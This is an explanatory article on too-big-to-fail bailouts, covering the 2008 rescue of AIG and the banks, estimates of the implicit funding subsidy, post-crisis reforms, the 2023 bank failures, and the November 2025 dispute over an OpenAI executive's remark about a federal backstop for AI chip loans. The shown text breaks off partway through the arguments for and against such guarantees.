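# Too-big-to-fail bailouts and the 2025 debate over a federal backstop for AI firms

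## How the rescues of AIG and the banks worked in 2008

In the autumn of 2008, the US government used public money to rescue the insurer American International Group (AIG) and the country's largest banks. People began debating the rescues again in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" for the loans that finance AI chips. She withdrew the remark the same day, but people were already asking again which firms the government would feel obliged to save.

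A bailout is public money or credit that a government gives to a firm that would otherwise default, so that some of its creditors or owners avoid losses. A firm is too big to fail if its collapse would cause such widespread damage that people expect the government to prevent it. The phrase entered common use in 1984, after federal regulators rescued Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits up to a fixed limit, promised to cover all of Continental's depositors and general creditors in full. At a hearing that September, the official who supervised national banks indicated that regulators would not let the eleven largest fail, and Representative Stewart McKinney said the country now had a new kind of bank, one too big to fail.

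The cost of rescuing a firm depends largely on whether it is illiquid or insolvent. An illiquid firm has enough assets to cover its debts but can't raise the cash by the time they are due. An insolvent firm owes more than its assets are worth. A central bank can lend to an illiquid firm and expect to be repaid, but lending to an insolvent one mostly shifts the loss from the old creditors to the central bank. In a panic it can be very hard to tell whether a firm is illiquid or insolvent, as it was with AIG, because that depends on the price of assets that nobody is buying.

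### How AIG ran out of cash

Before the crisis, AIG had more than $1 trillion in assets and 76 million customers, and regulators thought its ordinary insurance businesses were generally sound. The trouble started in a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. In a credit default swap, one party makes regular payments, like insurance premiums, and the other promises to pay out if a third party fails to repay a debt. The fullest official account of what followed is *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to oversee the bailout money.

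AIG sold this protection on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities that banks build from pools of other debts, in this case largely home mortgages. It covered only the "super senior" layer of each pool, which would lose money only after all the layers beneath it, some of them rated AAA, had taken losses. A payout seemed so unlikely that AIG held no capital against the swaps when it first booked them. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, told investors it was hard to see a scenario of "losing $1 in any of those transactions."

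He was nearly right in a narrow sense, because the unit suffered no loss from an actual default until the last quarter of 2008, when it lost $15 million. But AIG's models had left out collateral calls, which are demands for cash as security while the swaps are still running. The contracts entitled the buyers to an amount that depended on the market value of the CDOs, the CDOs' credit ratings and AIG's own rating. As mortgage defaults spread in 2007, the CDOs lost value, rating agencies downgraded them, and the buyers began to call for cash. The payments and write-downs weakened AIG, so the agencies downgraded it too, and each downgrade entitled the buyers to more. By the end of September 2008, AIG had posted $32 billion in collateral on swaps that covered $72 billion of CDOs. The Congressional Oversight Panel traced the losses to 125 of the unit's roughly 44,000 contracts.

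Meanwhile, AIG was also losing cash through its securities lending business. Its life insurers lent bonds to banks and brokers in exchange for cash, which the borrowers could reclaim at short notice by returning the bonds. Firms that lend securities normally keep that cash in something safe and quick to sell, such as short-term Treasury debt. From late 2005, AIG put much of it into mortgage securities, which by 2007 made up 60 percent of a $76 billion pool. After the swap losses frightened the borrowers, they asked for about $24 billion back between September 12 and September 30, 2008. At the end of that month, the lending program's mortgage portfolio of about $40 billion had a fair value of only $23.5 billion.

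### The Federal Reserve's loan

AIG's estimate of its cash shortfall doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion between Friday, September 12 and Saturday evening. By Sunday night its chief executive, Robert Willumstad, put it at $60 billion. Officials still hoped for a private rescue, like the banks' 1998 rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and on Monday bankers drew up terms for a $75 billion loan. That afternoon three rating agencies downgraded AIG, which triggered another $20 billion of collateral calls and termination payments. By Tuesday morning the banks had pulled out. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), the regional arm of the central bank that deals with Wall Street, adopted their loan terms and added $10 billion as a cushion.

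The Federal Reserve's authority to lend to AIG came from section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which at the time let it lend to a company in "unusual and exigent" circumstances if the borrower put up satisfactory collateral. So on the afternoon of September 16, New York Fed security staff went to AIG's headquarters, collected share certificates in its insurance subsidiaries worth billions of dollars, and carried them back on foot.

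The loan was for up to $85 billion over two years. AIG paid 8.5 percentage points above LIBOR, then the standard rate for lending between banks, plus an 8.5 percent fee on the undrawn amount and a one-time fee of 2 percent. The government took a 79.9 percent stake in AIG, and Willumstad lost his job. The terms hurt AIG's shareholders but imposed no losses on its creditors. AIG's borrowing under the loan peaked at $72 billion, according to the New York Fed's *Actions Related to AIG*.

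The loan averted a default, but the collateral calls continued, and AIG had drawn about $61 billion within two weeks. In October the New York Fed agreed to provide up to $37.8 billion more to replace the borrowers of AIG's bonds who were pulling out. In November the government reworked the package. The Treasury bought $40 billion of preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend ahead of ordinary shares, and the New York Fed set up two special-purpose vehicles, separate legal entities that borrow money and hold assets for one project.

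Maiden Lane II borrowed $19.5 billion from the New York Fed and bought mortgage securities from AIG's life insurers, which used the proceeds to help close the bond-lending program. Maiden Lane III used $24.3 billion from the New York Fed and $5 billion from AIG to buy the CDOs underlying the swaps from AIG's 16 bank counterparties, at a market value of about $27.2 billion. In exchange, the banks canceled the swaps, but they kept $35 billion of collateral that AIG had already handed over. In total they received $62.2 billion, roughly the full face value of securities that the market then priced at less than half that amount. Of that, Société Générale received $16.5 billion and Goldman Sachs $14 billion.

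Whether the banks should have taken a loss is still the most disputed question about the rescue. Officials told the Congressional Oversight Panel that they had faced a "binary choice" between collapse and a complete rescue, and Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed at the time, testified that only payment in full would stop the panic. The Panel rejected this and said the government could have pressed earlier for private money, or lent on condition that creditors accept discounts, though it conceded that the options had narrowed sharply by the final hours. UBS offered to give up 2 percent if the other banks did the same, but they refused. They had little apparent reason to agree, because by November the New York Fed had already lent tens of billions of dollars to keep AIG out of bankruptcy and could hardly threaten to let it fail. Any chance to bargain would have come before September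 16.

### Lehman, the banks and General Motors

The investment bank Lehman Brothers got no such loan. Over the same weekend, a group of financial firms agreed to finance $40 billion of its real estate assets so that the British bank Barclays could buy the company, but the deal failed, and Lehman announced its bankruptcy shortly after midnight on September 15. The next day, a money-market fund that held Lehman debt fell below $1 a share, which such funds almost never do, and investors began withdrawing cash from other money-market funds. The gap between the three-month rate at which banks lent to each other and the rate on Treasury bills rose from 1.16 percentage points on September 9 to 3.02 on September 17.

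Officials saved AIG a day after letting Lehman fail partly because New York Fed staff thought an AIG bankruptcy could do more damage. In a memo sent to Geithner at 3:16 on the Tuesday morning, they reasoned that AIG had retail customers and a more complex book of derivatives, that the markets expected its failure less, and that it would come on top of Lehman's. Federal Reserve officials have also said that AIG was solvent but short of cash, with valuable insurance companies to pledge, while Lehman lacked the collateral for a lawful loan. The economist Laurence Ball has disputed their account of Lehman. There were also doubts about AIG's solvency. One of the banks in the private talks told the Panel that AIG didn't have enough collateral for the loan it needed, and the company lost about $99 billion in 2008.

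After Lehman failed, the government moved from rescuing individual firms to a general rescue. On October 3 Congress passed the law that created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and authorized the Treasury to spend $700 billion on buying or guaranteeing "troubled assets". The Treasury put much of the money directly into banks in return for preferred shares, rather than using it to buy bad mortgages. The Congressional Budget Office (2024), which analyzes the budget for Congress, puts actual spending at $444 billion in its final accounts. Of this, $205 billion went to the main program of bank share purchases, $40 billion to extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America, and $68 billion to AIG.

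Part of the rescue took the form of guarantees, which required very little cash. The Treasury promised to cover up to $5 billion of losses on a set of Citigroup's assets, but paid nothing because the losses never came. From October 2008 the FDIC also guaranteed new bank debt, for a fee, so that lenders who no longer trusted a bank's balance sheet would still buy its bonds.

TARP also reached firms that were not banks. The law's definition of a troubled asset included "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the Treasury secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve chairman, judged necessary for financial stability. The Treasury used this provision to put $80 billion into the car industry, with General Motors the largest recipient. Officials feared for jobs and suppliers more than for a run on lenders, and they treated creditors quite differently than in the bank rescues. A bailout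 can keep a business running without repaying all its lenders in full, as General Motors' did. The company went through bankruptcy in June 2009 with Treasury funding. Its old shareholders lost their stakes, its bondholders gave up their claims for a minority of the shares in the new company, and the Treasury received a majority.

### Did taxpayers make a profit?

Government support for AIG peaked at about $182 billion. When the Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, Tim Massad, the official in charge of the program, told Bloomberg TV that it was "great we were able to realize a profit," a remark the Treasury posted the next day. *The Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), by the Congressional Budget Office, had projected a heavy loss, and the office's final accounts still show a cost. *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019), by the MIT finance professor Deborah Lucas, estimated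 a far larger cost for the crisis as a whole.

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Treasury, after the last share sale | AIG, with Federal Reserve and Treasury money together | $22.7 billion gain |
| Congressional Budget Office, early 2010 | AIG, TARP money only | about $36 billion cost |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2024 | AIG, TARP money only | $15 billion cost |
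| Congressional Budget Office, early 2010 | All of TARP | $109 billion cost |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2024 | All of TARP | $31 billion cost |
| Lucas, 2019 | All US bailouts of the crisis | about $500 billion cost |

The Treasury calculates the gain on the AIG rescue by subtracting the $182.3 billion committed from a total of $205.0 billion. It credits $17.7 billion of the gain to the Federal Reserve and $5.0 billion to itself. The gain is real, but the $205.0 billion includes commitments that the Treasury reduced or canceled, as well as money that came back.

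The Treasury reports a $5.0 billion gain on its own part of the AIG rescue, while the Congressional Budget Office reports a $15 billion loss. The most likely reason is the 79.9 percent stake in AIG that came with the Federal Reserve's loan, not with TARP. A trust held the stake until January 2011, when it was converted into ordinary shares owned by the Treasury. The Treasury counts what it earned from selling all its shares, whereas a count of TARP alone would exclude those TARP had not paid for. The budget office also works in present values, so it counts a dollar repaid in 2012 as worth somewhat less than a dollar spent in 2008.

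The government made a cash profit on its rescue of the banks. The Congressional Budget Office reports a gain of $16 billion on the main share purchases and $8 billion on the extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America. TARP as a whole lost money because of AIG, a $12 billion loss on the car industry, and $31 billion of mortgage aid, most of it grants.

Lucas's figure is so much larger partly because it covers more, including the takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which she treats as the largest bailout. She also measures fair value, which is roughly what a private investor would have demanded at the time to take on the same risk. Suppose the government lends $100 to a firm that has an 80 percent chance of repaying $110 and a 20 percent chance of repaying nothing. If the firm repays, the cash accounts show a $10 profit. But on the day of the loan, the expected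 repayment was only $88, and an investor would have paid less than that because the bad outcome would come during a slump. The government therefore gave away at least $12 when it made the loan, even if the firm later repaid it.

The budget office's own numbers illustrate the point. Its estimate for TARP fell from $109 billion to $31 billion as the feared losses failed to appear, and it describes the final cost as near the low end of what it had thought possible. One can object that prices in late 2008 were panic prices, and that a government able to wait out a panic should not value assets as a cornered investor would. That is a fair reason to think $500 billion somewhat high. It doesn't rescue the cash count as a measure of what the government gave away, since taxpayers carried the risk whether or not it came to anything. (Neither method puts a value on the collapse that the rescues may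 have prevented.)

Profits on individual parts of the rescue are even weaker evidence. The New York Fed made about $6.6 billion on Maiden Lane III, but the Mercatus Center's *The New York Fed's False Assertion of AIG Bailout Profits* objected that the vehicle was one small part of a much larger subsidy. The objection is a good one. Maiden Lane III could buy the CDOs at market price only because the banks had already received $35 billion in collateral from AIG, including $16.5 billion after the government's credit line opened. The gain on the vehicle leaves out those payments to creditors. Much of the value of the other rescues also went to creditors. Lucas estimates that the largest direct beneficiaries of the 2008 bailouts were the unsecured creditors of financial institutions, who had lent without collateral.

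## How an expected rescue changes lending and risk-taking

Lenders who got their money back in 2008 had good reason to expect the same treatment in the next crisis. When lenders expect the government to rescue a borrower, even though no contract obliges it to, economists say the borrower has an implicit guarantee. These lenders accept a lower interest rate, so the borrower benefits long before any crisis. The interest it saves is its funding subsidy.

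### What a lender charges

Take a one-year loan from a lender who wants to earn, on average, what a safe government bond would pay. The firm has a chance p of default. If it gets into trouble, the government rescues it with probability b and the lender gets everything back. The lender therefore loses money only when the firm fails and no rescue comes, which has probability q = p(1 − b). In that case the lender recovers a share R of the loan. If f is the safe rate, the lowest interest rate i that the lender can accept solves

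(1 + i)(1 − q) + qR = 1 + f

The left side is what the lender gets back on average for each dollar lent, and the right side is what the safe bond would have paid.

Suppose the chance of default is 5 percent, the lender would recover 40 percent, and the safe rate is 4 percent. If nobody expects a rescue, q is 5 percent and the lender charges about 7.4 percent. If the chance of rescue is 80 percent, q falls to 1 percent and the rate falls to about 4.7 percent. The difference of 2.7 percentage points is the funding subsidy, worth about $270 million a year on $10 billion of debt. The firm is just as likely to default as before, but the government has taken on four-fifths of the lender's risk without charging for it.

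The equation leaves out the extra return lenders usually want for losses that would hit them in a slump, which makes a rescue worth more to them. But it also leaves out the possibility that a rescue may repay them only in part, as happened to General Motors' bondholders.

### Why the owners gamble

A lender who could lose money has reason to watch the borrower. The lender can charge more as the risk rises or refuse to renew the loan, and the restraint this puts on the borrower is called market discipline. An expected rescue weakens this discipline and creates moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss.

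A hypothetical firm has 100 of assets, 90 of it borrowed at zero interest. It can choose a safe project that pays 104, or a gamble that pays 130 or 60 with equal chance. The gamble is worse because it pays only 95 on average. But if the government guarantees the lenders, the owners expect 20 from the gamble and 14 from the safe project, because they keep 40 if the gamble succeeds and lose only their own stake if it fails.

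Without a guarantee, lenders would get back only 60 if the gamble fails, which happens half the time. They would therefore have to demand 120 to recover 90 on average, leaving the owners 10 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails.

| Choice | Average total payout | Owners expect | Lenders expect | Government expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 104 | 14 | 90 | 0 |
| Gamble, lenders guaranteed | 95 | 20 | 90 | −15 |
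| Gamble, lenders at risk | 95 | 5 | 90 | 0 |

If the owners gamble, the guarantee makes them 6 better off but costs the government an average of 15, so the other 9 is lost.

Even without a guarantee, market discipline takes effort. If the lenders hand over 90 on the understanding that the firm will take the safe project, and can't see what it does next, the owners still do better by switching to the gamble. Lenders protect themselves by writing conditions into the contract, or by lending for short periods so that they can leave. A lender who expects a rescue has little reason to make that effort.

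### Why a promise of no bailouts is hard to believe

A government could discourage reckless lending by promising never to rescue anyone, but only if lenders believed it. They would then charge for the risk, firms would be more careful, and fewer would fail. When a large firm fails anyway, the reckless lending has already happened, and the government has to choose between paying for a rescue and letting the damage spread. Rescue usually looks cheaper. Lenders can predict this, so they discount the promise from the start. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out once a firm fails.

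Before 2008, governments tried to avoid the problem by refusing to say whether they would rescue a failing bank, a policy known as "constructive ambiguity". Lenders expected rescues anyway, so they accepted lower returns on the bonds of the largest banks.

The promise becomes even harder to keep when many firms get into trouble together. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models banks that fund long-term investments with short-term loans, and so need new loans in a crisis. The authorities can help by cutting interest rates, but a cut affects the whole economy, keeps bad projects alive and damages the central bank's credibility. This harm is much the same whether one bank needs help or fifty. The authorities will therefore let a single bank fail, but they have little choice except to step in when most banks have taken the same risk.

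Each bank's best choice then depends on what the others do. If only one bank gambles, it will probably fail by itself. If the others are all gambling, a cautious bank earns less in good years and gains little from its caution in bad ones, because the rescue saves its rivals too. In the model, banks even choose investments that will fail at the same time as everyone else's, contrary to the usual advice to diversify. Breaking up large banks would not help in the model, because fifty small banks with the same exposure would force the same rescue. Farhi and Tirole favor a limit on short-term debt instead. Size can still matter in practice, because the model leaves out the damage that one giant failure can do by itself, but the result implies that a firm can benefit from an implicit guarantee without being especially large.

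### How big the subsidy is

Nobody can observe an implicit guarantee directly, so economists infer it from prices. The simplest way is to compare the interest that large and small banks pay on their bonds, but this can mislead. In *How Big Is the Implicit Subsidy for Banks Considered Too Important to Fail?* (2014), the IMF, the international lender to governments in financial trouble, noted that the largest US banks had paid more than other banks over most of the previous decade, which suggested that they got no subsidy. However, they also had more debt relative to their assets. When the IMF compared them with banks that had borrowed about as heavily, it found that the largest banks paid less.

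Moral hazard distorts the comparison too. Suppose the firm in the first example responds to its 80 percent chance of rescue by taking more risk, which triples its chance of default to 15 percent. Lenders now charge it 6.0 percent. Without the guarantee, they would charge this riskier firm 15.3 percent, so the subsidy is 9.3 points. Comparing its rate with the 7.4 percent that a careful firm with no guarantee pays would put the subsidy at only 1.4 points.

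The IMF preferred two other methods. The first starts from a bank's share price, which should reflect only the risk that the bank gets into trouble, because shareholders usually lose everything in a rescue while creditors do not. The IMF used that risk to calculate what insurance against the bank's default should cost, then compared the result with the actual price of credit default swaps on the bank. The second method uses two ratings that agencies publish for a bank, one based on its own strength and a higher one that allows for government support. The IMF converted the gap between them into a difference in interest rates, using the historical link between ratings and bond yields.

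For 2013, both methods gave an estimated subsidy of around 15 basis points, or 0.15 percentage points, for the largest US banks. The estimates were 20 to 60 basis points in the United Kingdom, 25 to 60 in Japan and 60 to 90 in the euro area. Because these banks have such large debts, even small percentages amount to large sums. In 2011–12 the subsidy was worth roughly $15 billion to $70 billion for the biggest US banks and $90 billion to $300 billion for those in the euro area. The wide ranges show that these estimates are imprecise.

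The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found less sign of a subsidy after the crisis. Its report *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) used 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013 to compare the bond costs of banks with $1 trillion and $10 billion in assets, holding credit risk and other differences constant. The larger banks borrowed more cheaply in all 42 models for 2008 and 2009, but they had higher costs in more than half of the models for 2011 through 2013.

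Much of the fall in the subsidy could have come from banks becoming healthier, with lenders still just as sure of a rescue. An expected rescue is worth little when nobody expects a bank to fail. When GAO assumed that credit risk in 2010–13 was as high as in the crisis, its results suggested that large banks might still have had an advantage. The IMF similarly put the subsidy in 2013 at 15 basis points for the average large US bank but 75 for one already in distress, which was above the level before the crisis.

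In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) tried to separate the chance of failure from the chance of rescue, using the balance sheets of six of the largest US banks and the prices of their debt, shares and share options. Share and option prices indicate how close investors think a bank is to insolvency, and the price of its debt then indicates how much creditors expect to lose if it becomes insolvent. After 2008 the banks had more capital, yet creditors charged them more. At the same risk of insolvency, borrowing in the markets cost them about 170 percent more than before.

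According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), a summary of the research, the estimated chance that the government would not rescue one of these banks rose from about 5 percent before the crisis to between 10 and 20 percent after it. A change of this size can matter a lot to lenders because, in the break-even equation, the premium over the safe rate is roughly proportional to the chance of no rescue. If that chance rises from 5 to 13 percent, the premium becomes about 2.6 times as large, close to the increase that Berndt and colleagues measured.

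Falasconi (2026) reached a similar result in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, using a model in which banks adjust their borrowing as the chance of rescue changes. The premium large US banks paid rose by 34 basis points after 2010. Lower expectations of a bailout added 28 basis points and weaker assets added 18, while stricter capital rules reduced it by 12.

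| Estimate | Chance of rescue before the crisis | Chance of rescue afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Duffie, 2020 (draft of the study with Berndt and Zhu) | 65% | about 20% |
| Berndt and colleagues, 2025 | about 95% | 80–90% |
| Falasconi, 2026 | about 94% | 75% after the 2010 reforms, later about 85% |

The draft figures come from Duffie (2020), *Still Too Big to Fail?*. The same three economists raised their estimate from 20 percent in the draft to more than 80 percent in the published version, so the level depends heavily on the model. The decline is more reliable, because all three estimates show it. They conflict with a 2014 IMF finding that expectations of a bailout for US banks were still higher than before the crisis, mostly because of investment banks. The IMF relied on credit ratings, which it admits are slow to change, so market prices are probably the better guide. Even so, the two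 most recent estimates imply that lenders still think a rescue is far more likely than not.

### Do guaranteed banks take more risk?

It is harder to show that guarantees change what banks do, because governments usually grant them during a crisis, when banks would be changing their lending anyway. Germany offers a cleaner case, since it removed guarantees in a calm period and for legal reasons. The state had backed public banks, both the local savings banks and the larger Landesbanken, which belong to the federal states and the savings banks. Private banks complained to the European Commission that this was an unfair subsidy, and in July 2001 Germany agreed to end it.

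Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, matched the savings banks with their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. After the decision, the banks' lending changed as moral hazard would predict. They dropped their riskiest customers. The average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health, rose by 7.5 percent, the average loan shrank by 17.2 percent, and the remaining borrowers paid 46 basis points more. Banks that had been riskier before the decision, and so had gained most from the guarantee, changed the most. A control group of German banks that had never had the guarantee showed no such shift.

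But the Landesbanken took more risk. Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, compared their corporate loans with those of other banks and found that after July 2001 the Landesbanken lent to riskier borrowers, and at lower rates. The effect was strongest at those that stood to lose most from the change. The Landesbanken also became heavy sponsors of off-balance-sheet vehicles that bought mortgage securities with short-term debt, the kind of investment that went bad in 2007.

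A guarantee can also make a bank more careful. Cheap funding raises the bank's future profits, which economists call its franchise value, so it has more to lose by failing. Removing the guarantee immediately weakens that reason for caution. Market discipline is supposed to replace it, but Germany let the Landesbanken continue issuing guaranteed debt until July 2005. For four years, the banks had worse prospects while their lenders still had no reason to worry, and the banks used that time to borrow heavily.

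This explanation accounts for the Landesbanken, but it doesn't settle what happened at the savings banks. Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, studied the same savings banks as Gropp and colleagues and concluded that the banks took more risk after the reform. They argue that the Landesbanken's higher borrowing costs spread to the savings banks and reduced their franchise value. Savings banks get most of their money from insured depositors, who have little reason to monitor them, so market discipline is less likely to explain any improvement. The German evidence supports the view that guarantees affect risk-taking, but withdrawing one slowly may increase risk for several years.

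The American evidence concerns banks that actually received public money. In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2014) compared banks approved for TARP with banks the government turned down, using data on individual mortgages and corporate loans to control for credit demand. The banks that got the money went on to make riskier loans and buy riskier securities, mostly within the same asset class, for example by choosing a riskier mortgage over a safer one. Capital rules treat the two much alike, so the banks looked safer by the official ratios while their chance of default rose. The paper's slides give the funded banks' average beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the stock market, as 0.80 in 2008 and 1.01 in 2009.

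The government chose which banks to approve, so the two groups may have differed in ways that don't appear in the data. The study also left out the largest banks, as Esade's *Risky business* points out, so it is better evidence about public aid in general than about too-big-to-fail firms.

### The reforms, and the bank failures of 2023

Congress tried to make the no-bailout promise believable with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act lets the Federal Reserve make emergency loans only with the Treasury secretary's approval and through programs open to a broad group of borrowers. The Fed can't set up a program to save a single company, so the 2008 loan to AIG would be illegal today. The FDIC now needs Congress's approval to repeat its general guarantee of bank debt.

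Legal limits alone would leave officials with the same choice between collapse and rescue but fewer tools, so the act also created an orderly way for a giant firm to fail. Under the Orderly Liquidation Authority, the FDIC can take over a failing financial company, wipe out its shareholders, make its creditors absorb losses, and keep the essential parts running. The Treasury can lend money for the process, but the FDIC must repay it from the firm's assets or a levy on other large financial companies. Regulators later required the biggest banks to issue long-term debt that could absorb losses in such a case.

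Regulators also made banks fund themselves with more of their owners' money. The gambling firm above had only 10 of its owners' money. With 22 of equity and 78 of debt, its owners would expect 26 from either project. If they had any more equity, they would prefer the safe project, even if the government guaranteed all the firm's debt. Capital rules can therefore reduce the harm from a guarantee that remains in place. They are less effective against the kind of risk that Duchin and Sosyura found, which the official ratios didn't reflect.

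Lenders took the reforms at least partly seriously. The IMF found that the cost of insuring the largest banks' debt rose when President Obama presented the reform bill, a sign that investors thought a rescue was less likely. By 2014, two of the three main rating agencies had reduced or removed the government support they assumed for some large banks. But some investors told GAO that the new process might not work if several large firms failed together, as in Farhi and Tirole's model. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, concluded in its 2021 *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-to-Fail Reforms* that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to wind down, and that the benefits exceeded the costs. It also found gaps in the arrangements for handling failures.

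The next serious test came in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth-largest US bank, failed. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Regulators closed Signature Bank on March 12.

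Neither was on the list of banks that regulators considered important to the whole system. But that Sunday, officials invoked an exception for systemic risk and protected every depositor at both banks, insured or not. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans against the face value of their bonds, even if the bonds' market value had fallen. The failed banks' shareholders and bondholders got no protection. The FDIC first estimated that covering the uninsured deposits would cost about $16 billion, and it charged other banks to recover the cost.

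Officials thus rescued the creditors who could withdraw their money overnight and let the long-term ones take losses. This was less generous than the 2008 rescues. But the companies that had kept millions in a single bank without paying to insure the money learned that they hadn't needed insurance. Lenders can also learn that a firm's official status before a crisis is a poor guide to how the government will treat it during one.

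A week later Credit Suisse, which was on the official list, was on the verge of failing as well. Switzerland had a plan to keep the bank going by making its bondholders absorb the losses. Swiss officials feared that using it during a panic could set off a wider crisis, so they arranged a takeover by UBS instead. The government guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans and agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. Holders of about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds lost everything, while its shareholders, who would normally lose first, received about 3 billion francs.

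## What OpenAI's finance chief proposed, and how a federal guarantee of chip loans would work

In 2008 and 2023, the government stepped in after firms had started failing. Sarah Friar of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described a backstop that would be in place before anyone lent the money. A backstop is a promise to cover losses or supply funds if private money fails. Her version was a loan guarantee, a contract under which the government repays a lender if the borrower does not. Lenders would have that promise in writing, whereas the big banks' lenders had to guess whether a rescue would come.

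### The interview and the retreat

Friar spoke at a Wall Street Journal event on November 5, 2025, and the technology talk show TBPN played the clip the next day. According to the show's transcript, she began with a problem with collateral. OpenAI always wants to be on the newest chips, she said, so it matters "how long does a chip remain on the frontier?" It might be three years, five, or longer. Because computing power was scarce, OpenAI was still using some chips that had been around for six or seven years. Chips are much easier to finance if they stay useful that long, but lenders hold back if they don't, so OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments.

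The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal subsidy. Friar said she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen." She said the guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and raise the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of a loan as a share of the value of the asset that secures it. "So some federal backstop for chip investment?" the interviewer asked, and Friar answered, "Exactly." She also called AI almost a "national strategic asset" and mentioned competition with China. *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, includes a longer transcript. In it, the last question is whether anything tangible was in the works with the White House, and Friar said there was "nothing to announce."

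Late that evening Friar took back the remark, writing in a post that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" (quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). She said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", which was that government and the private sector both had a part in building industrial capacity. ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* fairly noted that she had never directly called for a bailout. But her correction is hard to reconcile with the transcript, in which she introduced the word herself and explained how a guarantee would affect the price and size of a loan.

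The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, posted that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major companies building the most advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. One of TBPN's hosts pointed out that this didn't rule out guaranteed loans, and said he expected to see them. On November 7 administration officials, speaking anonymously, went further than Sacks and said a financial backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

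Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post on November 6, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He said taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, and that if OpenAI got it wrong, "that's on us." He thought governments might build and own AI infrastructure themselves, keep the profits, and hold a "strategic national reserve of computing power." He acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees, but only for building chip factories in the United States. Republic World (2025) reported that OpenAI had not formally applied for any such financing.

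### What a guarantee does to a chip loan

Suppose a company borrows to buy $10 billion of AI chips and pledges the chips as security. If the chips lose value evenly over six years, they will be worth about $6.7 billion after two years. If they last only three years, they will be worth about $3.3 billion at that point. A lender who can't tell which will happen has to allow for the worse case, so it might lend 60 percent of the price, with the owners putting in the rest. If the government guarantees the whole loan, the lender no longer depends on the chips' value to be repaid and might lend 90 percent.

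Then the company defaults before repaying anything, and the chips sell for $3 billion. Leaving out interest and fees, the losses fall as follows.

| Billions of dollars | No guarantee | Full guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 6 | 9 |
| Owners' money | 4 | 1 |
| Raised by selling the chips | 3 | 3 |
| Owners lose | 4 | 1 |
| Lenders lose | 3 | 0 |
| Taxpayers lose | 0 | 6 |
| Total loss | 7 | 7 |

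The guarantee shifts $6 billion of loss to taxpayers without making the old chips worth more. Of that, $3 billion comes from the lenders and $3 billion from the owners, who had less of their own money in the project.

The total loss is the same only because the company buys the same number of chips in both cases, but companies want a higher loan-to-value ratio because it lets them buy more. With $4 billion of its own money, the company can buy $10 billion of chips at 60 percent and $40 billion at 90 percent. If the $40 billion of chips lose the same 70 percent of their value, the total loss is $28 billion. The owners still lose $4 billion, and taxpayers lose the other $24 billion. The loss could be larger, since selling four times as many used chips would probably push their price down.

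Whether the guarantee is a subsidy depends on what the government charges for it. If the chance of this default is 10 percent, the guarantee on the $9 billion loan costs taxpayers $600 million on average. A one-time fee of about 6.7 percent of the loan would cover that, although a private investor would charge more. If the government charged the full market fee, the company would get a larger loan but no funding subsidy. Friar said that a guarantee could "really drop" the cost of financing, which suggests she had a lower fee in mind.

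The government could also guarantee only part of the debt. If it covered 80 percent of the lenders' $6 billion loss, taxpayers would pay $4.8 billion and the lenders would lose $1.2 billion. The lenders would still have some reason to check the borrower's plans, but they would probably lend less than 90 percent.

### The arguments for and against

OpenAI had made the case for guarantees two months before the interview, in its September policy paper *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). The paper has a passage on "credit enhancement for chips", meaning outside support that makes a loan safer for the lender. Factories in East Asia make most of the world's advanced chips, so a war or blockade could cut off the supply. Companies will build chip factories in the United States only if they are confident of finding buyers. AI companies would be the natural buyers, and guaranteed loans would let them commit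 to large orders at lower cost. The paper compares this with past support for shipbuilding, aerospace and energy. It also presents the effort as a contest with China, which added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of the US grid.

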